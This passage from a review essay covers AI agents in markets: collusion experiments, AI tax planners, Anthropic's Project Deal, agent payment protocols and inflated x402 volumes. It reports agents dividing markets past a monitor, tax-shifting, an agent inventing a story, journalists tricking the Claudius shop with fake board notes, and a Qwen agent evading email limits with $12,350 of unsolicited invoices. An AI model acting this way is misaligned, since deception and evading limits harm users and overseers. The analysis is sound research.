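With outputs of 80 and 5, the market gets the worst score even though buyers pay less than under ordinary competition. Firms in the earlier experiment often settled near these quantities. With outputs of 38 and 22, both firms limit production and buyers pay the same price as in a divided market, but the score is zero. The monitoring program relied on similar measures, so it could easily miss this kind of collusion too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that penalties reduce market division, but much weaker evidence that they protect buyers.

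### When wording matters

Other experiments found that instructions had less effect than rules with consequences. In Diagon, telling agents to be honest or collaborative did not consistently reduce disputes over payment. Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive from four worlds, and the agents helped one another about as often as before. They also replaced political terms with neutral symbols in four worlds, and the agents still competed for office. But when running out of energy no longer stopped an agent, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four worlds. Agents still competed for puzzles, with 36 promises of access. Similarly, in Su's experiment with single agents, extra computing power improved results but talk of incentives did not.

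Wording can still have large effects. A short explanation improved bids in Zhu and colleagues' auctions, and an instruction to be patient raised prices in Keppo and colleagues' study. Instructions may work best when they explain a rule or set an agent's goal, and worst when they forbid something that the goal rewards. The firms in the Cournot experiment were still instructed to maximise long-run profit, so the ban conflicted with their main task. More capable models might follow the ban better.

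Whether enforcement works also depends on who carries it out. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) covers a public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. When players could pay to punish others, people's contributions in the final round rose by about 12 tokens, while those of language-model agents fell by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. The program in the Cournot experiment imposed fines automatically, so its success doesn't show that agents would police one another.

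### Learning which taxes work

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) uses simulation to search for tax rules. Its agents are reinforcement-learning programs that gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A separate program, the planner, sets a tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each simulated year, and every agent receives an equal share of the revenue. The agents learn to increase their own welfare, while the planner learns to increase a chosen measure of social welfare. Because each side keeps changing the other's situation, the agents practised under random taxes before the planner began to optimise.

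A formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez sets tax rates according to how strongly incomes respond to tax. In a simple economy that met the formula's assumptions, the planner learned almost the same rates. In the trading economy, equality multiplied by productivity was 12% higher under the planner's taxes than under the formula's with four agents, and 8.6% higher with ten. The formula doesn't account for how one agent's response to a tax affects others. When the tax on a high bracket rose, the most skilled builder bought fewer materials, so the poorest agents earned less even though they never paid that rate.

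The choice of measure affected which tax looked best. The Saez tax always beat a version of US federal tax under a measure that gave more weight to people with low incomes, but often lost to it under equality multiplied by productivity. The economy without taxes was the most productive and the least equal. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the rankings also depend on the assumption that agents have no responses outside the model.

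Later studies replaced these programs with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 workers with biographies based on US census data. Its planner's taxes raised social welfare by 93% compared with US rates, while a version of the Saez tax tuned by trial and error raised it by 114%. The welfare measure gives much more weight to workers with low incomes, so these figures don't mean that workers were almost twice as well off.

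The planner did much better when it changed taxes less often, because workers needed about 120 steps to adapt. It reached 90% of the best possible welfare when it changed taxes every 128 steps, but only 62% when it changed them every 8 steps. This is a problem for Tomašev and colleagues, who hope overseers can fix a bad mission by changing its rewards quickly. Overseers could stop an obvious failure quickly, but would have to wait to learn whether the new rewards were better. Voting on the planner did not reliably protect everyone. In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other, and the third's welfare was about 25% lower.

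In *TaxAgent* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which simulated 50 households, a language-model planner outperformed the Saez tax, again on equality multiplied by productivity, although the Saez tax kept inflation lower. The untaxed economy was the least productive, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found. The two studies define productivity differently and model different economies. Until such simulations give consistent results for an untaxed economy, they are more useful for finding side effects than for choosing a tax rate.

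### Ways round the rules and ways out

High-earning agents in the AI Economist learned to pay less tax by moving income between years. Suppose the tax takes 40% of the first 100 coins an agent earns in a year and 10% of anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in total, but one that earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other pays only 50. The planner's taxes still beat the alternatives despite this shifting. The shifting did not appear under the US-style tax, whose rates rise with income. But the agents could change only when and how they worked, and could not hide income, open false accounts or move to another economy.

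The other market experiments tested evasion even less. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to stay below the monitor's fixed thresholds, and that their market had no entry or exit. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that such experiments often have only two agents and a fixed way of interacting. Agents leave Diagon only when the market removes them, and leave Zhang and Shang's worlds only when they run out of resources.

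In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents played a public goods game. Each round, they could join a group whose members could punish one another or a group without punishment. The reasoning models tended to take advantage of others' contributions. In a similar experiment with people (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), most players avoided the group with punishment at first, but nearly all had joined it by the end.

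Based on the Cournot figures, a firm in a real market could raise its profit by about 25%, from $1,444 a round under competition to $1,800 in a divided market, by leaving for a market without penalties. Buyers would have the opposite incentive, because they would pay $70 there instead of $63.33. Enforcement might therefore survive if buyers' agents compare prices across markets and refuse to follow the sellers, but none of these experiments gave buyers that choice.

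## Experiments in which agents trade for real people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which agents traded people's own belongings, so their deals had consequences for real people, unlike in the Cournot and puzzle experiments, where the agents represented no one. The market ran for a week in December 2025 among 69 volunteers from the company's San Francisco office.

### An office market

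Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers went into the agent's instructions. Each volunteer had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where a program gave them turns in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They haggled in ordinary language, and their users could not step in or approve a purchase.

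Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, led to real exchanges, and the volunteers didn't learn which one until after a survey about all four.

In the real market, the agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. People then met to hand over the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Afterward, 46% of participants told Anthropic they would pay for a service like this, but they were employees who had volunteered and received $100 to spend, so they were probably more favorable than the general public.

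Some deals showed how little the agents knew. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which suited his taste but not his needs. Another agent made up a story about moving house while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog. That story did no harm, but a seller's agent could do a lot of harm by inventing details about a bicycle's brakes.

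### The cost of a weaker agent

Users with Opus did better than users with Haiku on most measures. The table gives Anthropic's estimates of the difference. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equal. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
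| Deals completed per user | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. The average user bought about three items and sold about three in each market. At that rate, the price differences alone would leave a Haiku user about $15 worse off, on a budget of $100. Worse prices only move money from one user to another, but a missed deal can leave both sides without a trade they wanted.

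Anthropic assigned the models at random and had the same people offer the same goods, with the same instructions, in every market, so that it could compare the prices different models got for the same item. Otherwise, Opus users might have got higher prices just because they owned nicer things. In an extreme case, a broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Of the items that sold in both mixed markets, 44 had an Opus seller in one and a Haiku seller in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. The estimates in the table use all 161 items that sold at least twice, and separate the effect of the seller's model from that of the buyer's.

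The random assignment of models makes a causal reading fairly convincing, but which items sold, and to whom, was not random. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of the price difference comes from better searching, and the figures overstate its advantage in bargaining. A designer choosing between better search and simpler bargaining would need to know how much of the difference came from searching and how much from bargaining.

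Averages across different goods are less reliable. Items sold for an average of $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated extra amount a Haiku buyer pays for the same item.

### Unequal models from other developers

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had found similar gaps without human participants. They paired nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba to haggle over real electronics, vehicles and houses. Both sides saw the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had a budget, and the two agents had up to 30 rounds to agree.

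The seller's model affected the price much more than the buyer's. For a product that retails at $1,000, changing the buyer's model moved the average price by at most about $26 when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to $149 when GPT-3.5 was buying. In Project Deal, the two effects were almost equal. The difference between the experiments may come from what each side knew, since buyers and sellers in Project Deal both had private limits.

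GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5 when selling the same goods. GPT-3.5 was already old by 2025, so few users would face a gap that wide. But Zhu, Sun and colleagues also compared six sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, and the larger versions generally got bigger discounts as buyers and made higher profits as sellers.

Buyer agents also sometimes spent more than their budget, and seller agents sometimes accepted less than the wholesale cost. Buyer agents with large budgets gave in sooner, even though they had instructions to get the lowest possible price. This could be a problem in a market with equal budgets, because a seller's agent would know exactly how much every buyer started with. Sealed-bid auctions are less exposed to this problem than haggling is.

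### Gaps that users didn't notice

The volunteers in Project Deal rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Volunteers were more satisfied with Opus's deals by about 0.2 points out of 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic also asked people to rank the sets of purchases and sales their agents had made in the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku one. This is weak evidence that users can't tell the difference between the models. The result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had chosen Opus, so a survey this small would usually miss a real preference of 17 to 11. Neither mixed market led to any exchange of goods,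 so people were also judging hypothetical results. Some may have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars.

Still, users will probably often miss such a gap, because someone who sees only their own few deals can't tell a weak agent from bad luck. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in contracts on the release of datasets, with Claude agents trading for imaginary clients. In one version, clients with a Claude Sonnet agent earned 12.5 more units of simulated profit per episode than clients with a Haiku agent, a difference of only 0.67 standard deviations of individual profit. If profits follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Haiku client would still earn more than a randomly chosen Sonnet client about 32% of the time.

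Shahidi and colleagues expect demand for agents to depend partly on their quality. That would normally push developers to improve weak agents, but users who can't tell that their agent is costing them money have little reason to switch.

### Instructions and knowledge of the user

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Some volunteers asked their agents to lowball other people, while others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic adjusted for this. Their items were not significantly more likely to sell, and aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

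The agents followed instructions about style well. One volunteer asked his agent to talk like a cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. But people chose their own instructions, whereas models were randomly assigned, so the comparison of instructions is less convincing than the comparison of models. In an experiment with human participants, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that users' prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affected how well their agents performed. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that results still vary substantially between people who delegate their bargaining. It is therefore too early to conclude that skill in writing instructions doesn't matter.

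Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled on an open trading floor. Each person also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check how well the agent understood its user.

The agent and its user agreed on which of two books was better for 61% of the possible pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, compared with 22 or 23 by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the agent still got about 18 pairs wrong.

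Those errors were the main problem. According to Chen and colleagues, agents in Project Swap traded for 201 people, who ended up with an average score of 0.55 by their own rankings when 0.89 was attainable. About 85% of the shortfall came from the agents' imprecise picture of what people wanted, and the rest came from everything else, including bad trading. Shahidi and colleagues had predicted this kind of problem, because people can't fully state what they want.

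Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating results more than the instructions. But a better negotiator can't do much for someone whose tastes it has misunderstood. If this holds in larger markets, a user who spends twenty minutes explaining what they like may gain more than one who pays for a stronger model. It could also create a second inequality, between people who find it easy to describe their preferences and people who don't.

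### Equal budgets with unequal agents

Tomašev and colleagues hope the equal-budget auction, which would give everyone the same credits, will reduce the advantage of a more capable agent. Project Deal gave everyone the same $100, and the gap between Opus and Haiku users still appeared. Equal budgets may prevent rich users from outbidding everyone else, but this experiment suggests that users with weaker agents will still get less for the same money, at least where agents haggle.

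Ranking the four results in the survey is close to applying the envy test, and 11 of 28 people preferred what the weaker agent had got them. An operator that waited for users to envy one another or complain could therefore miss the gap for a long time. It would do better to copy Anthropic's method by occasionally giving randomly chosen users a different model, with their consent, and comparing the prices they get for the same goods.

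The size of the gap in other settings is harder to predict. The volunteers were colleagues trading small items, some of whom wanted to be kind to one another, and both models came from one developer. Companies that trade for profit would have stronger reasons to exploit a weak agent, but goods with a well-known price leave less to bargain over than a second-hand painting does.

### A minimum standard for agents

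A market could refuse agents that fall below a certain standard, and *BazaarBench* (2026) offers one way to test them. It puts agents in a simulated marketplace where individuals sell to one another, and checks their claims and actions against records of who owns each item, its condition and what the agent has already promised. An agent that sold the same bike twice, or described a broken one as new, would fail. A test of whether agents stay within their budgets would catch the overspending that Zhu, Sun and colleagues found.

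Such tests would protect users from the worst agents but wouldn't close the gap, because selling a bike for $38 breaks no rule. A standard for bargaining skill needs a different measure. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* compares agents' deals with what game theory predicts for fully rational bargainers, including how soon they agree and how they divide the gain. A regulator could use that comparison to set a minimum standard. But the theory only works for a precisely defined bargaining problem, and an agent that met the standard could still lose to a better one. None of these studies tested whether a minimum standard makes a market fairer.

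### Telling people about the agents

Disclosure could mean telling users how their agent compares with others, though none of these studies tried it. The experiments suggest it would be useful to report something like the average price an agent gets for standard items, because users can't work this out from their own deals.

Disclosing that a bargainer is an AI measurably worsens the deals it gets. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), a preregistered experiment, players labelled as human offered an average of 3.30 points to opponents labelled as human and 2.37 to opponents labelled as AI. Players labelled as AI also offered less to others with that label. In agreements between two players, players labelled as human earned about 7 pence more. Presenting the AI as someone's delegate didn't noticeably reduce the difference in earnings. The label would therefore put people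 who delegate at a disadvantage in a market where others bargain for themselves, but not in one where everyone uses agents. Showing which model an agent runs on may also do harm, since trade between model families fell in Diagon when agents could see this.

*Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested how information about the market itself affected all six pairings of four models from different developers, including GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.3. Fuller information raised every pairing's bargaining score by 8 to 78 points when there was little to gain from a trade. In double auctions, it made every pairing do 5 to 15 points worse. A rule requiring agents to reveal as much as possible could therefore help in one kind of market and hurt in another.

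### Less haggling

If haggling causes the gap, a market could use posted prices instead, so that a buyer's agent only has to accept or refuse. This should help weak buyers most. In Chupilkin's simulation, posted prices also captured more of the possible surplus than bargaining in pairs.

Even with posted prices, someone has to choose the price. In Project Deal, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers competed. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer bargained it down to $35. If each had sold at its asking price, the gap would have been $20 instead of $30, so most of the gap came from the asking prices. One example can't show how much posted prices would narrow such gaps in general.

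An auction would suit the ruby better, because several people wanted it and their bids would have set the price. An auction would not help with the broken bike if only one person wanted it. Zhu, Shah and Parkes found that a clock auction greatly reduced weaker models' bidding errors, and they note that clock auctions also improve human bidding. They cite a 2022 study that traced the benefit to seeing the price rise and learning when rivals drop out, while bidding step by step added little by itself. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, but it concerns bidding errors, not the prices real users pay.

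A change that narrows the gap can also make a market worse at paying the right people. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, a monitor supplied the news that agents traded on. Paying it for every report, instead of only for new evidence, cut the profit gap between Sonnet and Haiku clients from 12.5 units to 2.9, averaged over six simulated worlds. But in a separate set of 40 worlds without Claude agents, the same change raised the number of wrongly settled contracts from 0.80 to 2.22 per world.

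### More human control, or one agent for everyone

Users might also protect themselves by checking their agents' decisions. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) tested this with 243 people, who played three bargaining games in groups of three. Depending on the game, they could use an AI advisor, a coach, or a delegate that acted for them. They preferred the advisor to the delegate by 44% to 19%, but only access to the delegate significantly increased the groups' total gains. The same model powered all three, and its proposals created more value than people's own. With the advisor and the coach, people often changed or ignored those proposals in favor of the trades they would have made anyway.

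This fits a wider pattern that Chen and colleagues cite. Across 106 experiments, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. User approval may still be useful for preventing unwanted purchases, since the man with two snowboards could have stopped the purchase in seconds. A sensible compromise might be to let users veto a deal but not rewrite it, though *Choose Your Agent* didn't test this.

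The most radical remedy is to give everyone the same agent, as Wharton's Course Match does in effect. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) compared one shared agent with a separate agent for each user, using simulated users in four settings, such as sharing a computing budget or placing a group food order. Groups did worse with separate agents in all four. The separate agents sometimes overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about them. Designating a leader and stating priorities clearly helped the agents share a budget, and some of the failed food orders succeeded when agents had to read their messages before ordering.

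A shared agent removes the capability gap because everyone uses the same one. It suits a food order, where people mostly want the same outcome. But the buyer and seller of a folding bike have opposing interests, so an agent that serves both needs a rule for dividing the $27 difference between $38 and $65.

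## Agent commerce outside the laboratory

Tomašev and colleagues predicted that a vast, permeable agent economy would emerge by accident. Outside experiments like Project Deal, agent commerce has grown much as they predicted, without an overall designer. By late 2026, payment companies, shops and cryptocurrency exchanges had each built parts of such an economy. These parts are also open to the wider economy, as predicted, because they run on ordinary money or on digital tokens that people can exchange for it. But agent commerce isn't vast yet, and in the most widely used payment system, most payments only move money between linked accounts.

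### One payment, step by step

That system is x402, an open protocol that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed with Cloudflare. According to Visa, the name comes from "402 Payment Required", a code that web engineers reserved in 1997 for future payments to load a page. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes how a payment works. Suppose an agent wants a file that a data seller offers for 1 cent.

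1. The agent requests the file from the seller's server.
2. The server returns the 402 code and the price.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer 1 cent in USDC, a digital token worth one US dollar, and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that processes the payment, checks the signature, records the transfer on a blockchain and covers the blockchain's fee.
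5. The server sends the file.

Visa's totals imply an average payment of about 14 cents, which is too small for the fixed fee on a card payment.

No person approves the payment. Hodge, of the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, points out that this leaves no place for a confirmation step or a review queue, so the automatic hold that Tomašev and colleagues propose would need a new stage between steps 3 and 4. Existing fraud controls also fit badly, because each payment is too small to trigger a check on value and agents make far more payments than a person would. If the file is useless, the agent may not get its cent back. Visa says there is no settled way to reverse a bad payment once money has moved through a chain of agents. Mistakes are also hard to prevent by practising, because almost none of the 124 x402 providers in one directory lets an agent rehearse a payment, according to *x402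 Leads the Market for Agents* (2026).

### Proving that the user agreed

A shop that sells to an agent needs to know that the agent's user allowed the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with signed documents called mandates. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for secure logins, one mandate covers what the user wants to buy and another covers how they want to pay. Both start "open", with only the user's limits, and become "closed" when the agent has a final basket and an exact price.

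For example, a user might sign open mandates for two concert tickets at no more than $200, on a particular card, and go to bed. When the tickets go on sale, the agent finds two for $180, and the closed mandates tie the user's permission to that purchase. If the agent tried to spend $250, the shop and the card company could see that the user hadn't agreed to it. Version 0.2 of the protocol added support for purchases like this one, with no human present, according to Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

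A mandate is good evidence of what a user authorised, but it can't show that the agent bought the right thing. It probably wouldn't have stopped an agent in Project Deal from buying its user a second, identical snowboard, since the purchase broke no limit. AP2's website lists accountability for fraudulent or incorrect purchases among the problems that current payment systems can't solve. Mandates partly solve this problem, because they provide proof when an agent overspends. But if an agent buys something within its limits because of a malicious web page, the user, the agent's provider and the shop can still blame one another.

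### Shops that kept their own checkouts

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe took a more closed approach with their Agentic Commerce Protocol, which connects shops to ChatGPT. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy things without leaving the chat. Walmart offered about 200,000 products this way from November. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers were about a third as likely to buy something this way as when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. Those who clicked through may already have been keener to buy, so the checkout may not explain the whole difference.

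Walmart ended its trial, and in March 2026 OpenAI dropped the first version of Instant Checkout, saying it was not flexible enough. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) says that merchants can use their own checkouts while OpenAI focuses on helping people find products. Walmart now runs its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and takes payment through its own system. Forrester found that most merchants with ChatGPT apps also seem to send customers to their own sites to pay.

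Sparky resembles the platform-supplied "bowling-shoe" agents that Shahidi and colleagues described. But shops have not generally shut out other agents. *Shopify Opens Store Checkouts to AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, let agents that operate a web browser check out at all its eligible merchants. This fits the prediction that competition would keep shops open. However, one company opened all those shops to agents at once, and presumably could close them just as quickly. A boundary might therefore need agreement from far fewer parties than the collective action argument suggests.

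### Marketplaces where agents hire agents

Agents can also hire one another for real money, as they did for simulated money in Diagon. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace for this in June 2026, after a private trial with 50 firms. Ramesh (2026) reports in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* that agents find and pay each other in tokens pegged to the dollar, and that their owners don't need a standard OKX account. The company's marketing chief thinks commerce between agents could be worth a trillion dollars within five years.

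Commerce between AI agents outside the laboratory is still small. ASPERN's *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, an online tracker, counts 413,569 jobs between agents on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase runs, and a total of about $1.0 million settled between agents. If the two figures cover the same jobs, the average job paid about $2.40. The tracker also shows that 446 addresses account for 87% of the agent payments it covers, and that about half of the addresses that ever paid did so only once.

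The ratings that agents could use to choose a supplier are poor. Ten addresses wrote 38% of the 817,827 ratings that ASPERN found, and 89% of the rated agents have only one rater. Hodge adds that public registries don't check whether people own the agents they claim. An honest newcomer with one good review therefore looks much like a swindler who wrote their own. Verified identities and proof of personhood are supposed to solve this problem.

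### Who could stop these systems

The table compares the systems by how open they are, what money they use and who could halt them.

| System | Who can take part | Money | Who could halt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x402 | Anyone with a digital wallet | Almost entirely USDC | Facilitators, for the payments they handle; Coinbase and the issuer of USDC, for many more |
| Google's AP2 | Any shop or payment company that adopts the standard | Cards and other existing payment methods | The shop or the payment company, one purchase at a time |
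| OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | Merchants that connect to ChatGPT | Ordinary money, usually at the merchant's checkout | OpenAI or the merchant |
| Shopify's checkout | Browser agents, at eligible shops | Ordinary money | Shopify |
| OKX's marketplace | Developers who connect an agent | Dollar-pegged tokens | Probably OKX, at least within its marketplace |

Each system has a designer, but nobody designed how they fit together, so the economy as a whole is spontaneous in Tomašev and colleagues' sense. All five are also permeable, because none has a separate agent currency with limited conversion into ordinary money, so someone who loses 100 USDC has lost $100.

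Companies can sometimes stop payments even in an open system. TFTC, a website that favours Bitcoin, objects in *95% of Agentic Payment Value Now Flows Above $1, Chainalysis Data Shows* (2026) that x402 depends on USDC and on a blockchain that Coinbase controls. This dependence could help with containment, because a regulator would know which companies to contact in a crisis. But these companies can stop payments mainly because of how they built their products, and an agent could move to another token or blockchain.

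### How much of the trade is real

Outsiders can't count card purchases that agents make, but they can count x402 payments because the blockchain is public. However, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised transfer of USDC. The record also doesn't show whether an agent, a simple script or a person paid, or whether the buyer and the seller are the same person.

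Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. They identified the payments by the facilitators that handled them, then traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went next. They found that 21.2% of the payments, with more than half the total value, were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 63.8% passed between wallets that shared a source of money or showed other signs of a link. The remaining 15% went to wallets with no known link to the payer.

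In November 2025, three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times and then all stopped within two seconds of each other. A separate group of 337 wallets sent 31.6 million payments, worth about $416,000, to a single seller, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the group. The net cost was under $7,000. Some people have a reason to make such payments because public rankings order services by the number of payments they receive, and facilitators cover the fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $356,000.

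Other analysts used different methods. Converting their totals to monthly averages makes them easier to compare.

| Source | Generous estimate per month | Strict estimate per month |
|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | $2.2 million not provably fictitious | $20,000 that reached a listed service from an unlinked payer |
| Hodge | $1.6 million after removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with few buyers | $5,000 to $11,000 from payers that look like agents |
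| Visa | $1.3 million without known tests and self-dealing | none |
| a16z crypto | $1.6 million without known self-dealing | none |
| x402intel | $1.2 million, not screened | $32,900 traced to listed sellers |

The generous estimates are similar, although Visa helps build agent payment systems and a16z crypto, which published *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, invests in the field. The article reports that the figure circulating for the same month was $24 million, 15 times its own estimate. The strict estimates are about a hundredth of the generous ones. They measure different things, so they don't confirm one another, but all are tiny. For comparison, the 69 volunteers in Project Deal traded just over $4,000 worth of goods in a week.

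The true figure could be well above the strict estimates. x402intel's *What is the latest verifiable floor for x402 settlement activity?* (2026) counts only payments matched to a listed seller, which leaves out private services. Hodge's test excludes payers that always pay the same price, on the assumption that they are scripts, but an agent that buys one kind of data every day would look the same. Some of the linked wallets that Ling and colleagues found may belong to a company that holds money for many real customers.

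Even the real payments don't look much like a market. Ling and colleagues describe them as separate stars, each with one seller at the centre and its own buyers around it. Among the 40 largest sellers, a typical pair has no buyers in common, and money almost never flows back from a seller to a buyer. A crash at one seller would therefore have few ways to spread to the others. This economy is fairly well contained for now, although nobody planned it that way. That protection would disappear if agents began to buy from many sellers and resell to one another, the kind of trade the DeepMind researchers expect.

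The same data contain something close to a test of steering. On 1 January 2026, the largest facilitator began to charge for each payment, and daily payments fell by about 684,000, the start of the largest lasting fall in the series. If the fee caused the drop, it worked like the charge that Tomašev and colleagues propose for near-duplicate database entries, and a company's pricing decision may have done more to reduce fake payments than any rule made for that purpose. But some of the groups of wallets behind the fake payments were winding down in the same month, and Ling and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

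### Agents with a shop or a bank account

A few companies have given agents whole businesses to run. In one trial, Anthropic put an agent called Claudius in charge of a vending machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists negotiated with it over Slack and twice talked it into cutting all its prices to zero. The first time, they persuaded it to embrace its "communist roots". The second time, they showed it fake notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the authority of its AI supervisor. Claudius also ordered and gave away a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

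The journalists were trying to break the shop, so ordinary customers would probably have cost it less. Still, a public market will include some people who try the same thing. Signed documents, like those in the proposed boundary controls, would have exposed the fake board notes but would not have helped against the first trick, which used only argument. A fixed minimum price that the agent couldn't change would have stopped both tricks.

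Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which the agents caused trouble without anyone provoking them. Seven agents, each running on a different model, had 72 hours, a computer, an email address and a bank account with $300, and were told to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 emails, spent about $360 and attracted 11 genuine visitors, and their only revenue was $5 that one agent paid itself.

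The agent running on Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's public code for faults. When its email provider limited its messages, it bought a second email service, which blocked it after 113 more messages. It then noticed that Stripe emails each invoice to the customer, so it got round the limits by sending strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350. It had considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was a "legitimate sales action". An agent running on Grok 4.5 also hit its email limits and sent another $81 in invoices. Bottleneck Labs stopped the Qwen agent when recipients complained, and cancelled every invoice.

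The trial ran each model once, with an instruction that set no limits, so it can't show how often agents would behave this way in normal use. But it does show a weakness in controls that cover one channel at a time, because both email limits worked and the agent still got around them through a payment company. The trial also helps check simulation results. Andon Labs' simulation supplied customers for its profitable vending business, but these seven agents had to find their own, and most of them chose to sleep for much of the three days.

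Agents under test have also acted on outside systems that nobody meant them to touch. Anthropic reported such cases in October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, and OpenAI did so in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Anthropic then suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, and OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live access.

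### Supervised trials

Those restrictions create sealed test environments rather than markets. The nearest thing to an intentional sandbox economy is a regulator's trial, and the UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has gone furthest. In its AI Live Testing scheme, firms test products on real customers under supervision. Retail Banker International reports that the second group of firms, which includes Barclays, Lloyds and the payments company GoCardless, is testing several uses of AI, among them payments by agents. Testing began in April 2026 and should finish by the end of the year, with an assessment to follow in early 2027.

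A second scheme, the FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, gives firms data and computing power to develop products. Its current group has access from 13 July to 31 December 2026 (FCA, *Supercharged Sandbox*). Russell (2026), in *TrueLayer selected for FCA's Supercharged Sandbox to test agentic payments*, says the group focuses on agent payments and the FCA chose 21 firms from 199 applicants. His company, TrueLayer, is testing whether agents can pay securely from a customer's bank account.

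So far, the regulator has mostly reported on demand. The FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) found that 37% of applications involved AI, up from 31% in 2025, but this doesn't measure how well agents handle money. The FCA (2026) also promised a report on good and poor practice in financial AI by the end of the year.

Policy has moved faster than the evidence. The FCA promised "no new rules" on AI in a speech earlier in 2026, *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation*. By October it was planning a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out what it expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in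 financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA's main concern is agents that move money, borrow or invest at speed and scale, and that some products may need authorisation before launch.

The UK trials could provide some of the data that the boundary proposals lack, such as how often an agent pays the wrong person or a monitor blocks an honest payment. They are much less likely to show whether equal budgets or circuit breakers work, because each firm is testing its own product with ordinary money and the published plans don't include a shared market where the firms' agents trade with one another.

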